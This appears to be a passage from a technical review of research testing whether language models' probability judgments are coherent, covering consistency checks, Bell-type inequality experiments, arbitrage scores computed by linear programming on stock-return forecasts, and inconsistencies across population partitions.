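Averaged over all ten checks, this forecaster would score about 0.042 on the arbitrage metric and 0.167 on the frequentist metric. Both scores are better than o1-mini's, which were 0.06 and about 0.25, and the frequentist score is also slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.172 on the 2028 benchmark. A combined score can therefore rank an uninformed forecaster above a well-informed one, so testers should at least report separately the three checks that catch constant answers.

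A slightly cleverer forecaster passes all ten. It gives every simple event 50% and treats different events as independent, so "A and B" gets 25%, "A or B" gets 75%, and "B given A" gets 50%. It has to recognize "and", "or", "not" and "given" in a question, but it doesn't need to know anything about the events. Passing varied checks therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has a model of the world. Still, it is reasonable to expect that a language model that hasn't learned such a trick will find varied checks harder to pass than a single one.

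The checks can also miss incoherence itself. The forecaster that gives three events 0.5 each and each pair 0.1 passes the And check for every pair. It also passes Consequence, because it rates "A and B" less likely than A. Most of the other checks need extra answers, which the forecaster can calculate from each pair's probabilities: 0.9 for "A or B", 0.4 for "B but not A", 0.2 for "B given A" and 0.8 for "B given not A". These all pass. Only CondCond involves three events at once, and it requires only that 0.5 × 0.2 × P(C given AB) equal P(ABC). The forecaster can pass it by answering 0.5 for P(C given AB) and 0.05 for P(ABC). The forecaster then passes all ten checks, although a bettor can be certain of winning against it.

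Checks that allow for noise can also miss a large inconsistency that builds up through small differences. Suppose a forecaster gives four successive rewordings of a question probabilities of 0.50, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.75. Each neighboring pair passes under both metrics, so a tester who compares each wording only with the next would accept all four, even though the first and last differ by 25 percentage points.

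Fluri and colleagues had already warned that finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary generate the checks that a forecaster is most likely to fail, much as the chess search did with positions. This should find more violations, but an adversary limited to these ten checks on the three events would still find none.

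## Bell-type tests on language models and answers that shift with context

The answers to a ring of questions can pass every smaller test and still be incoherent, so rings are a natural place to look for errors that simple forecasting checks miss. Between 2024 and 2026, three research groups tested language models with Bell-type inequalities and reported violations, in one case millions of them. But these inequalities reveal something new only if the answers to a shared question agree across both pairings, and in these experiments they mostly did not agree.

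### Tigers that growl and cats that meow

Aerts and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini for a good example of "The Animal Acts", where "acts" means making a sound. They used two pairs of animals (horse or bear, tiger or cat) and two pairs of sounds (growls or whinnies, snorts or meows). Each test combined one pair of animals with one pair of sounds, so the model picked one of four combinations, such as "the horse whinnies". The four tests form a ring, so the CHSH inequality applies, with its limit of 2.

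In a guided conversation, both models gave answers with the largest possible sum, 4. Aerts and colleagues then had each model repeat the four tests 81 times, to match an earlier experiment with 81 people, and used the share of each answer as its probability. One prompt encouraged imagination and originality, and the other left that instruction out.

| Who answered | CHSH sum |
|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 |
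| ChatGPT, imaginative prompt | 2.25 |
| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 |
| Gemini, imaginative prompt | 2.12 |
| Gemini, neutral prompt | 4 |

Aerts and colleagues concluded that human and artificial language share a non-classical structure resembling quantum entanglement. Sienicki (2026) objected in a published comment that a CHSH sum calculated from prompts is not by itself a Bell test. A Bell test in physics assumes that the state of the particles doesn't depend on which questions the experimenters choose, but a language model's internal state changes with the prompt, which includes the question. Sienicki also pointed out that a sum of 4 exceeds the quantum limit, so it can't be a sign of stronger quantum entanglement.

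### Subtracting the shifts

With the imaginative prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 61.7% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but only 14.8% of the time when they were snorting and meowing. This is sensible, because tigers growl and cats meow. But if the two figures were forecasts of one event, a bettor could buy a bet on it at 0.148 and sell it at 0.617, for a sure gain of 0.469. Comparing the two numbers would be enough to prove the incoherence. Bell's inequality assumes that they are equal, so its violation shows nothing more.

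The psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov and colleagues developed Contextuality-by-Default, which tests whether any contradiction remains after allowing for answers that shift with context. It treats a question as a separate variable in each pairing, so a ring of four questions has eight variables. If the two versions of a question have probabilities p and p′, their answers can agree with probability at most 1 − |p − p′|. The data count as contextual only if no joint distribution of all the variables can fit them while making every question's two versions agree that often.

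The correction follows from the ring inequalities. Linking the two versions of each question turns a ring of n questions into a ring of 2n variables, where the limit is 2n − 2. Each new link has a correlation of at most 1 − 2|p − p′|. Let S be the largest sum of the original correlations with an odd number of minus signs, and let Δ be twice the sum of all the differences |p − p′|. The longer ring then requires S + n − Δ to be at most 2n − 2, so the data are contextual only if

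$$S-(n-2)-\Delta\;>\;0.$$

The excess over the usual limit must be larger than the total shift. In the earlier ring of four with a sum of 2.8, the excess is 0.8. If one event had a probability of 0.5 in one pairing and 0.6 in the other, the shift would be 0.2, and an excess of 0.6 would remain.

For ChatGPT's answers to the imaginative prompt, the calculation is as follows.

| Choice | Probability in one pairing | Probability in the other | Shift |
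|---|---|---|---|
| Horse over bear | 0.543 (growls or whinnies) | 0.667 (snorts or meows) | 0.247 |
| Tiger over cat | 0.617 (growls or whinnies) | 0.148 (snorts or meows) | 0.938 |
| Growls over whinnies | 0.481 (horse or bear) | 1.000 (tiger or cat) | 1.037 |
| Snorts over meows | 0.951 (horse or bear) | 0.185 (tiger or cat) | 1.531 |

The shifts add up to 3.75, which is more than the excess of 0.25, so none of the excess remains. The same is true of the human answers, where the shifts add up to 3.78 and the excess is 0.42. For ChatGPT's neutral prompt, the published probabilities and correlations are inconsistent for one pairing, but the shifts add up to at least 4.5 whichever figures are used. The excess can never be larger than 2, so none remains there either.

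If a model always gives the same answer to each pairing, it can reach the maximum sum of 4 only by making at least one choice differently in the two pairings that include it. That is a shift of 2, which cancels the whole excess over the limit of 2.

Aerts and colleagues reply that the ban on such shifts applies to experiments on distant particles, whereas words naturally change one another's meaning when people combine them. That is a fair description of language, but if "tiger or cat" means something different beside "growls" than beside "meows", it is two separate questions, and ordinary probability can describe the answers to both.

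### Fifty-two million rings of three

The largest experiment used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that can fill in a missing word. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, gave it sentences with an ambiguous reference. After "There is an apple and a strawberry", BERT had to fill the blank in each of these, one at a time:

- The ___ is red and the same one is round.
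- The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
- The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

Each adjective raises the question of which noun it describes, the apple or the strawberry, and the three sentences link these questions in a ring. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Lo and colleagues kept the probabilities of the two nouns and rescaled them to add up to 1. They built 51,966,480 examples from 866,108 pairs of nouns in the Simple English Wikipedia, using the five adjectives that most often described both nouns in each pair.

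The phrase "the same one" sets the first two correlations to 1, and "the other one" sets the third to −1. S is therefore 3 in every example, above the limit of 1, regardless of BERT's output. BERT's probabilities affect only the overlaps, which agree exactly only if BERT gives each noun a probability of 50% in all three sentences.

After the Contextuality-by-Default correction, 36,938,948 examples (71.1%) still counted as contextual. A stricter correction, which Vallée and other physicists derived for noisy experiments, left 77,118 (0.148%). It requires the contextual fraction to exceed the signalling fraction multiplied by twice the number of tables. The signalling fraction is the smallest share of the tables that has to be set aside for the rest to agree. In these examples the contextual fraction is always 1 and there are three tables, so the signalling fraction must be below 1/6, which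 means each noun must have a probability between 41.7% and 58.3% in every sentence.

The two corrections can give opposite results. Suppose BERT gives "apple" a probability of 99% in all three sentences. The round one and the sweet one then each have the same probability of being the apple wherever they appear, but the red one's probability is 99% in the first sentence and 1% in the third. Subtracting this shift of 1.96 from the excess of 2 leaves 0.04, so the example is contextual under the first correction, but it fails the second by a wide margin.

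Most of the examples are close to this borderline, because BERT usually preferred the same noun in all three sentences. The 71.1% figure therefore depends heavily on tiny probability differences in examples where the answer about one adjective almost completely reverses.

Among the 1% of noun pairs with the most similar meanings, the shares rose to 81.8% and 0.50%. Lo and colleagues found that the distance between the two nouns in BERT's internal representation predicted contextuality better than the other measures they tried. BERT tends to be less certain which of two similar nouns belongs in the blank. In the full set, though, this distance explained less than 1% of the variation in the shifts.

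Even the 0.148% is weak evidence about BERT's beliefs. The three sentences can't all be true of one apple and one strawberry, because "red" and "round" describe the same fruit, "round" and "sweet" describe the same fruit, and "sweet" and "red" describe different fruits. Lo and colleagues wrote that contradiction into the sentences, and BERT never had to accept all three.

### Separate copies of a model

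Keeping the questions apart is one way to stop answers from shifting. In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) gave sentences with two ambiguous words to language models playing different characters, two on each side of the Bell test, and asked each character what both words meant. Another model call then sorted every interpretation into one of two meanings. Four of their eight runs gave sums above 2. The highest, 2.8, came from a run of only five trials, while the largest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83. They warned that overlap agreement might have failed and that this could explain the sums above 2.

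*The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) reports about 32,700 trials of the test across 32 models. Four copies of a model, which shared no information, read the same kind of sentence, for example as a bus driver or as someone haunted by past mistakes. Of 1,621 combinations of model, words and settings, 577 (35.6%) gave sums above 2, and some reached 4. Agostino and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed meanings inside the models could not account for the models' interpretations.

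The design makes that conclusion hard to accept. Each copy is given only its own character, so its answer can't depend on the character it is paired with. Every trial produces one answer from each of the four copies, so the frequencies of the answer combinations form a joint distribution. If one averages the products of these answers in the ordinary way, the sum can't exceed 2, whatever the models answer.

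The high values must therefore have another source. Each combination had only ten trials, and chance can push the sum above 2 if the correlations come from different trials or some answers are missing. The 2026 study also rescales the four products from each trial before calculating the correlations, which may produce sums that ordinary averaging cannot.

This makes it hard to find quantum-like behavior in a chatbot. If the model reads both questions, it can adjust either answer to fit the other. If separate copies read one question each, they are ordinary computer programs that don't communicate, and by Bell's theorem they can't violate the inequality in the long run.

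Asking the questions in sequence doesn't rule out a classical explanation either. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove that a classical system can reproduce any pattern of answers to successive questions if its state may change after each one. A chatbot's state does change, because each answer becomes part of the text it reads before giving the next.

None of these experiments asked for forecasts. Rings of forecasts are still worth testing, because a forecaster's answers can agree on every overlap and be incoherent as a whole.

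### Do separate answers express one set of beliefs?

Contextuality-by-Default treats a question as new in each pairing, so no shift in the answer counts as an inconsistency. This doesn't work for testing forecasts, because rain on Tuesday is the same event whichever question comes with it. If every session counted as a new question, no set of forecasts could ever be incoherent. The opposite assumption, that all of a model's answers should fit together, also needs an argument.

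Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that the requirement to be coherent applies to some models and not to others. A belief is an internal state that is supposed to be true, so it is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to match the text instead, and a good match may well be incoherent because people contradict one another in writing. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give a model the goal of truth. The model then ought to be coherent, because incoherent probabilities are needlessly inaccurate. On this view, failing a coherence test is a fault in a chatbot trained to be truthful but not in a model trained only on text.

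Even when a chatbot's probability judgments are incoherent, the cause is unclear. The chatbot may have failed to meet the standard of coherence, or it may have faithfully learned the contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues think that distinguishing these explanations requires training models from scratch on text of known consistency. The distinction matters for judging whether the chatbot is rational, but much less for someone using its forecasts, because at least one of them is wrong in either case.

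They measure the strength of a model's belief by how likely it is to answer yes rather than no, whereas most tests collect the probabilities it states. If the model has a 45% chance of answering yes to "Is it the case that p?", a 15% chance of answering no and a 40% chance of avoiding the question, its degree of belief in p is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. They treat a statement such as "the probability is 75%" as a claim about a probability and set it aside. A model could therefore fail a test of stated probabilities even if its degrees of belief were coherent.

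Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that models asked in separate sessions are bound to be open to Dutch books. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and a model is unsure which of three coherent sets of probabilities is right. Its chance of stating a particular probability for a claim is the total weight of the sets that assign that probability to the claim.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
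|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second set | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third set | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Average answer | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it assigns 30% to A, 40% to B and 30% to "A or B". With bets that pay $100, someone using these probabilities would buy A for $30 and B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30. The payoffs cancel, so the bettor loses $40 whatever happens. Choosing answers at random according to their weights makes the problem worse, because the model can then give conflicting answers to the same question.

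The example assumes that the model's weights for different questions reflect the same underlying possibilities, and that the model is sufficiently unsure which number to state. Goldstein defends both assumptions at length, arguing that training encourages these conditions because text contains many different claims about probability and a good predictor spreads probability across them.

But the average answers in the last row are coherent, since 21% and 25% add up to 46%. Goldstein notes that a person who was unsure of the chances would use these averages, and a tester can obtain them by asking the model each question many times. So the argument applies to single answers, not to every way of eliciting a probability. In practice, averaging removed only about half of the violations in Yuan and colleagues' forecasts, which suggests that real models also break the first assumption.

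Goldstein allows that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it can read its earlier answers. Once it has said 30% for A and 40% for B, where A and B are mutually exclusive, a capable model can work out that "A or B" must be 70%. Each conversation might then count as a separate agent with its own beliefs. On this view, a test across sessions compares the beliefs of different agents, and a failure shows only that no single coherent agent gave all the answers. Testing within one conversation also has a weakness, because the model can pass by doing arithmetic on its first answers, even if those were arbitrary.

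The two accounts also differ on what makes something a belief. Goldstein objects that the degrees of belief defined by Hofweber and colleagues don't combine with desires to produce actions, as a person's beliefs do. Experiments can partly test for that connection.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and then, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, on 200 cases per task with five repetitions.

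If a stated probability sums up all of a model's information about the diagnosis, the model's decision should add no information. For example, suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of heart disease. If the disease is more common among those it then diagnoses than among the rest, its decisions must reflect information that the 30% left out. All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed this test, though the failures were usually small. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama.

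The models could have failed without hiding anything. A model that stated its belief with some random error would also fail, because its decision would provide a second measurement of the same belief.

Another test checked whether higher stated probabilities consistently shifted decisions towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly broke the pattern. Yamin and colleagues prove that nothing beyond these two tests can be checked from stated probabilities and decisions alone, without knowing what the model values. Passing both would show that the model behaves like a roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs, but it wouldn't rule out deliberate deception.

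They also tested coherence directly, by checking whether the probability of a condition equaled the weighted average of its probabilities across the values of another patient attribute. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a standard statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A failed coherence test therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its stated probabilities when it acts. It may well act on them, and then the contradictions can affect its decisions too.

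## Testing a whole set of forecasts at once by linear programming

Once a tester has listed the possible worlds, a single linear program can check a set of forecasts against every constraint that coherence imposes. Two papers published in August and September 2026 used this test to score language models. They found incoherence in all kinds of models, although on the main set of questions, testing three answers at a time would have been enough to detect it.

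### Scoring a model by the best bet against it

Andrews proposed scoring a model by its arbitrage profit. A linear program computes this profit from all the stated probabilities together, whereas earlier checks each tested a single consequence of coherence.

The tester has to specify which combinations of answers are possible. Andrews suggests building the questions from a set of possible worlds. For example, a tester could describe tomorrow's weather by whether it rains in Boston, whether it rains in New York and whether Boston gets at least an hour of sun. That makes eight worlds, and each question is whether the real one belongs to a certain group. The tester then knows every logical relation between the questions before asking the model anything. Andrews also recommends asking some questions in several wordings, so that differences between the answers count as incoherence, and having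 a second model search for questions that the first answers inconsistently.

The proposal also covers choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a shopper's purchases at different prices fit some stable set of preferences exactly when they satisfy a condition that a computer can check. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of this kind in 2023, but the experiment involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. A larger set of choices might have revealed more inconsistencies.

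### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar applied the probability test to stock returns. They drew 50 trading days between August 15 and December 23, 2025, and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. They divided the next day's return by the standard deviation of the stock's previous 60 daily returns and sorted the result into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

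The four ranges give fourteen events: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. This excludes the empty group and the group of all four, which is certain to contain the return. The model received the 60 past returns but not the stock's name, and it answered each question in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. Of these, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that they used for all follow-up experiments.

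In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two halves of the range add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a bet on each half for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a bet on the whole range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the range, the bet on one half pays what the bettor owes on the whole range. If it falls outside, no bet pays, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 either way.

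The linear program could have used bets on all fourteen events, but the best bet used only three, so a three-event check would have caught the error. The forecasts for those events break the rule behind the But check of Paleka and colleagues, which compares the probability of "A or B" with the sum of the probabilities of its non-overlapping parts.

GPT-OSS-120B had a mean arbitrage profit of 0.002067, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0015 to 0.0027. The arbitrage profit equals the largest correction needed for coherence, so the model's worst answer to the fourteen questions needed a correction of about 0.2 percentage points on average. The profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding can't explain the average, because rounding answers to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

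The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.1994. Its answers needed corrections of about 20 percentage points, roughly a hundred times as large. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15, ahead of newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rank is partly due to selection, because Andrews and Sarkar chose it after early trials on other data suggested it was unusually coherent.

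More coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence, but only 32 did in accuracy. A tester therefore needs far fewer questions to distinguish models by coherence than by accuracy.

Part of the correlation is automatic, because incoherence itself worsens the Brier score. By the projection theorem, it adds at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003, to the score of a forecaster whose largest necessary correction is 0.1994, whatever the outcomes. That is around a seventh of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores. Some of the models were trained on text written after the stock returns were known, so their forecasts may reflect memorized outcomes, which would affect the accuracy figures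 but not the coherence figures.

### Three events are enough for one stock

These fourteen events are all the events that the four ranges can form, except the impossible one and the certain one. For a complete set like this, passing every test of size three guarantees coherence.

So whenever the linear program finds a positive profit in the one-stock test, some test of at most three events would find one too. The fourteen events form only 364 groups of three, so a tester could check them all. The main results, including the hundredfold difference between models and the correlation with accuracy, are therefore not evidence of incoherence that small tests would miss.

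The whole-set test can still measure the incoherence better. If a forecaster gives each single range 23.5%, each pair 50% and each triple 75%, the four single ranges add up to 94%. Buying bets on all four guarantees a gain of 0.015 per unit staked. The best combination of bets on any three events guarantees only 0.010, for example by buying bets on two single ranges and on the pair covering the other two.

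### Questions that link two stocks or two days

Questions about two stocks leave more room for hidden errors. For each of the 50 dates, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of both stocks and asked it 44 questions, with 14 about each stock alone and 16 about a combination of ranges, such as both returns being below −1.

Putting the 28 single-stock questions into one set adds no new contradictions. If each stock has a joint distribution within a given distance of its answers, treating the stocks as independent combines the two into one distribution that is equally close. The profit for the combined set is therefore the larger of the two separate profits. Adding the sixteen combinations, however, raised the mean profit by 0.00244, more than the entire profit in the one-stock test.

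Andrews and Sarkar also asked about periods of up to four days. Adding events such as the stock rising on both of two days again raised the profit. Comparisons between periods of different lengths are less reliable, because every prompt mentioned the whole period, and the model's answers about the next day were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

Adding questions can only raise the arbitrage profit, so these results don't show whether the links between questions matter or just their number. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions each. In the two-stock version, every set contained the four ranges for stock A and four combinations. A linked set used all four combinations for one of A's ranges, which must satisfy

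$$P(A\text{ in range }i)=\sum_{j=1}^{4}P(A\text{ in range }i\text{ and }B\text{ in range }j).$$

A dispersed set instead used one combination from each of A's four ranges. No equation connects these combinations to the ranges, so each one only has to be no more likely than its range.

The linked sets were more incoherent, by 0.00097 on average for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. Both differences were well outside the margin of error, so the extra incoherence doesn't come only from asking more questions.

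A three-event test can check the relation behind the two-day difference, where a linked set splits one of the first day's ranges into two cases, depending on whether the next day's return falls in the same range. The two-stock equation involves five events, so a four-event test can check only part of it. Such a test can detect when three combinations add up to more than the range that contains them, but not when all four add up to less. The two-stock result is therefore the study's best evidence that models make errors that very small tests could miss. It isn't conclusive, because the average difference doesn't show how often the combinations added up to too little.

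### The incoherence that small tests leave behind

No study appears to report how much incoherence remains in a language model's forecasts once all the small violations are gone. Andrews and Sarkar report only the profit for each whole set. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) arranges tests in a hierarchy by size and notes that tests of any fixed size take little computation, while testing full coherence is NP-hard. Kotawala (2026) comes closest to measuring the remaining incoherence, but does so for agents that combine several models, where each model's answers can be coherent even if the combined answers are not.

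Work on true-or-false claims has the same gap. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that checking claims in pairs isn't enough. Yet in one of its main test collections, every planted contradiction involves only two claims, and the paper doesn't measure how many conflicts remain after the pairwise ones are removed.

If the answers to the fourteen one-stock questions pass every test of size three, the whole set is coherent and there is nothing left to measure. For the 44 two-stock questions, the incoherence that the small tests miss could be zero or large. Suppose a forecaster gives each range a 25% chance for each stock, with 50% for every pair of ranges and 75% for every triple, but gives each of the sixteen combinations only 5%. The forecaster passes all 135,751 tests of size four, because the missing probability could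 always belong to the combinations left out of the test. But the sixteen combinations add up to only 80%, so buying all of them guarantees a gain of 0.20, or 0.0125 per unit staked. That is about six times the mean profit for GPT-OSS-120B in the one-stock test.

An analyst could measure the remainder from Andrews and Sarkar's existing answers by moving each list of 44 answers to the nearest list that passes every test of size four, then computing the arbitrage profit that is left. The result would show whether the combinations in real forecasts fall short as the example does, or whether nearly all the incoherence comes from errors that two or three answers can reveal.

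### Changing the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar asked the same fourteen one-stock questions in different ways and got very different results. The table compares each variation with asking GPT-OSS-120B one question per session.

| Change | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| All fourteen questions in one prompt | Almost none left |
| Each question together with its opposite | Lower |
| Adding counts of past returns in each range | Lower |
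| Averaging up to five answers | Slightly lower |
| Pairs of questions with weaker logical links | Higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Prescribing a forecasting procedure | Much higher |
| Adding an irrelevant note | Usually higher, up to about tenfold |

Averaging helped little because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its incoherence was therefore mostly stable across repeated answers. Averaging helped much more with the forecasts of Yuan and colleagues.

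The prescribed procedure was for the model to count how many past returns fell in each range, start from those proportions and then use its judgment. This raised incoherence substantially, even though it would seem to make answers more consistent. One possible reason is that the model adjusted the starting proportions differently in each session.

The irrelevant notes included remarks about coffee, a phone battery at 70% and feeling optimistic about the stock. One of the most harmful came from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%". The same note accompanied all fourteen questions, though they covered different events, some of them opposites. If it moved every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, initially coherent answers for the four ranges would add up to 118% instead of 100%, allowing a sure gain of at least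 0.045 per unit staked. A note about optimism might contain some information about the stock, but the revised probabilities should still be coherent.

### Asking together or separately

When GPT-OSS-120B saw all fourteen questions in one prompt, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar difference outside finance, in forecasting questions about politics, economics, technology and society. It tested three models on 30 groups of related questions, ten for each of three rules: rewording a question shouldn't change its probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, and an event shouldn't be more likely than one it implies.

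In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the groups for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 groups for Gemma 4, an open Google model. The paper concludes that the models can apply the rules but are inconsistent across chats because they lack a shared, lasting representation of their beliefs.

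This is a reasonable reading of the results, but the checks were small and even slight violations counted. A model can also pass a joint test by arithmetic. For the fourteen stock questions, it only needs to choose four probabilities that add up to 1 and then add them in different combinations.

Joint questioning may also work less well for large sets. He and colleagues gave models about 30 claims at once and asked for the largest consistent subset. In a collection built from small edits to Wikipedia, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept, while a method that repeatedly found a small conflict and removed one of the conflicting claims kept 97%. In another collection, the same model kept 98% when it judged all the claims at once, so the difficulty depends heavily on the material. Nobody has reported a comparable test with dozens of linked probabilities.

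People usually ask a chatbot one question at a time, and different people ask related questions in separate sessions, so Andrews and Sarkar made separate sessions their standard method. Someone who wants coherent forecasts can ask for them together, but a joint test doesn't show what most users receive.

### Exact conditions for pairs of beliefs

Other researchers have looked for coherence in a model's internal activity instead of its stated answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wanted to measure how well a model's belief holds up when the model assumes other things that it doesn't reject. They trained classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a statement is true, false or neither. "Neither" covers statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk.

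For a believed statement P and another statement x, they also probed the conditional "Given x, P". In the logic they use, the conditional counts as neither when x is false, and otherwise it has the same value as P. They proved that the probabilities for P, x and the conditional fit together exactly when four conditions hold:

- The conditional is no more likely to be true than P is.
- The conditional is no more likely to be false than P is.
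- The conditional is at least as likely to be neither as x is to be false.
- The conditional is no more likely to be neither than the probability that P is neither plus the probability that x is false.

These conditions are clearly necessary. To show that they are also sufficient, Dies and colleagues construct a table with a row for each value of x and a column for each value of P. In the row where x is false, they put the probability that the conditional does not account for. For instance, the entry for "P is true" is the probability that P is true minus the probability that the conditional is true. The four conditions ensure that no entry is negative. They divide the remaining probability between the row where x is true and the row where x is neither true nor false, in proportion to the probabilities of those two values.

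The tests covered about 29.7 million pairs of statements across 12 open models and three subjects. No model was exactly coherent on more than 0.21% of the pairs in any subject, but the corrections needed to make the probabilities coherent were fairly small. The root mean square correction per probability was 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words.

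We can learn little from the tiny share of coherent pairs alone, because the test allows almost no numerical error. The model believes P, so the probability that P is false is often close to zero, and even a slightly larger probability for the conditional breaks the second condition. The errors may also come partly from the probes, since Dies and colleagues trained one for single statements and another for conditionals.

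Dies and colleagues state that passing the test for every pair would not show that a single joint distribution exists for all the statements. Testing the whole set with a linear program that lists every possible world is infeasible, because the city questions involved about 1,200 statements per model, each with three possible values, which makes more than 10⁵⁷⁰ worlds. Nobody has shown that these statements have the kind of simple structure that would allow a shortcut.

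### Limits of the whole-set test

The stock study covers one subject, and all its experiments with prompts and linked questions use one model. Less coherent models might respond differently to the same changes. The size of the profit also depends on the set of events, so scores are harder to compare when the sets differ. Andrews and Sarkar asked the fourteen questions about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead and found mean profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are nearly four times the profit for the next day, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

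Solving time grows only polynomially with the number of worlds and events, but the number of worlds limits how many linked questions the program can handle. With four ranges per stock, two stocks have 16 combinations of ranges, ten have 1,048,576, and twenty have more than a trillion. Andrews and Sarkar's largest sets of forecasts covered four days and needed only 256 worlds.

The tester also has to know every logical relation between the questions. If one is missing, the program allows impossible worlds and can miss incoherence. For example, if the program doesn't include the constraint that one of the ten candidates must win, it will accept a forecast of 9% for each. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this problem by defining the ranges precisely. For the distant trading days, they also told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed, because the company's disappearance would otherwise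 have been a fifth possibility.

Imposing a relation that doesn't hold causes the opposite error. Suppose a tester treats "the stock will rise" and "the stock will fall" as if exactly one of them must happen. A forecaster who gives each a 48% chance and leaves 4% for an unchanged price is coherent, but the program returns a sure gain of 0.02 per unit staked. The tester's mistake alone produces this gain, which is about ten times the mean profit that Andrews and Sarkar found for GPT-OSS-120B.

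## Answers that do not add up across partitions and multi-part agents

If 60% of a country's adults live in cities, and 70% of them support a new law against 40% of everyone else, then overall support must be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 58%. The general rule is the law of total probability. If exactly one of several cases z must hold, then

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

A model can give a believable answer to each question behind such a sum and still break the rule. The ExpEvidence check of Paleka and colleagues uses two cases. Several 2026 studies use more, and one looks at agents in which different models answer different parts of a question.

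### Estimates for groups and for everyone

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) split populations in two, then split each half again, and so on. They described each group to a model, collected its estimates and combined them into an estimate for the whole population. The combined estimate should be the same at every level of splitting, but it often differed for the frontier models they tested.

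When the models answered as members of the groups, totals built from small groups often matched human data better than the models' direct estimates. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy. They conclude that models have information about the parts that they don't reliably use when asked about the whole. But combining many answers also averages out random errors, which could produce the same improvement without any extra information.

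A study of census areas makes that second explanation less likely, at least for population counts. A census tract's population is exactly the sum of its block groups' populations. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for the populations of 30 tracts in and around Chicago and their 89 block groups, one area at a time. The sum of GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group estimates differed from its tract estimate by a median of 12.0%, and Grok 4.7's by 12.6%. Random variation between runs would explain a difference of only about 5% or 6%.

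They then tested three OpenAI models on 300 tracts. Sixty of these contained a single block group, so the tract and the block group were the same place. The models still estimated a population 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the place a block group.

The mismatch seems to arise because a model that is uncertain about a place moves its estimate towards the typical size for that kind of area. This is sensible for each area on its own, but the estimates may not add up. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a neighborhood and answers 4,000 for any tract and 1,200 for any block group. Its block group estimates sum to 1,600 less than its tract estimate in a tract with two block groups, and 2,000 more in a tract with five. The models' actual errors followed this pattern. In tracts with six or seven block groups, the sums exceeded the models' own tract estimates by 24% to 44%.

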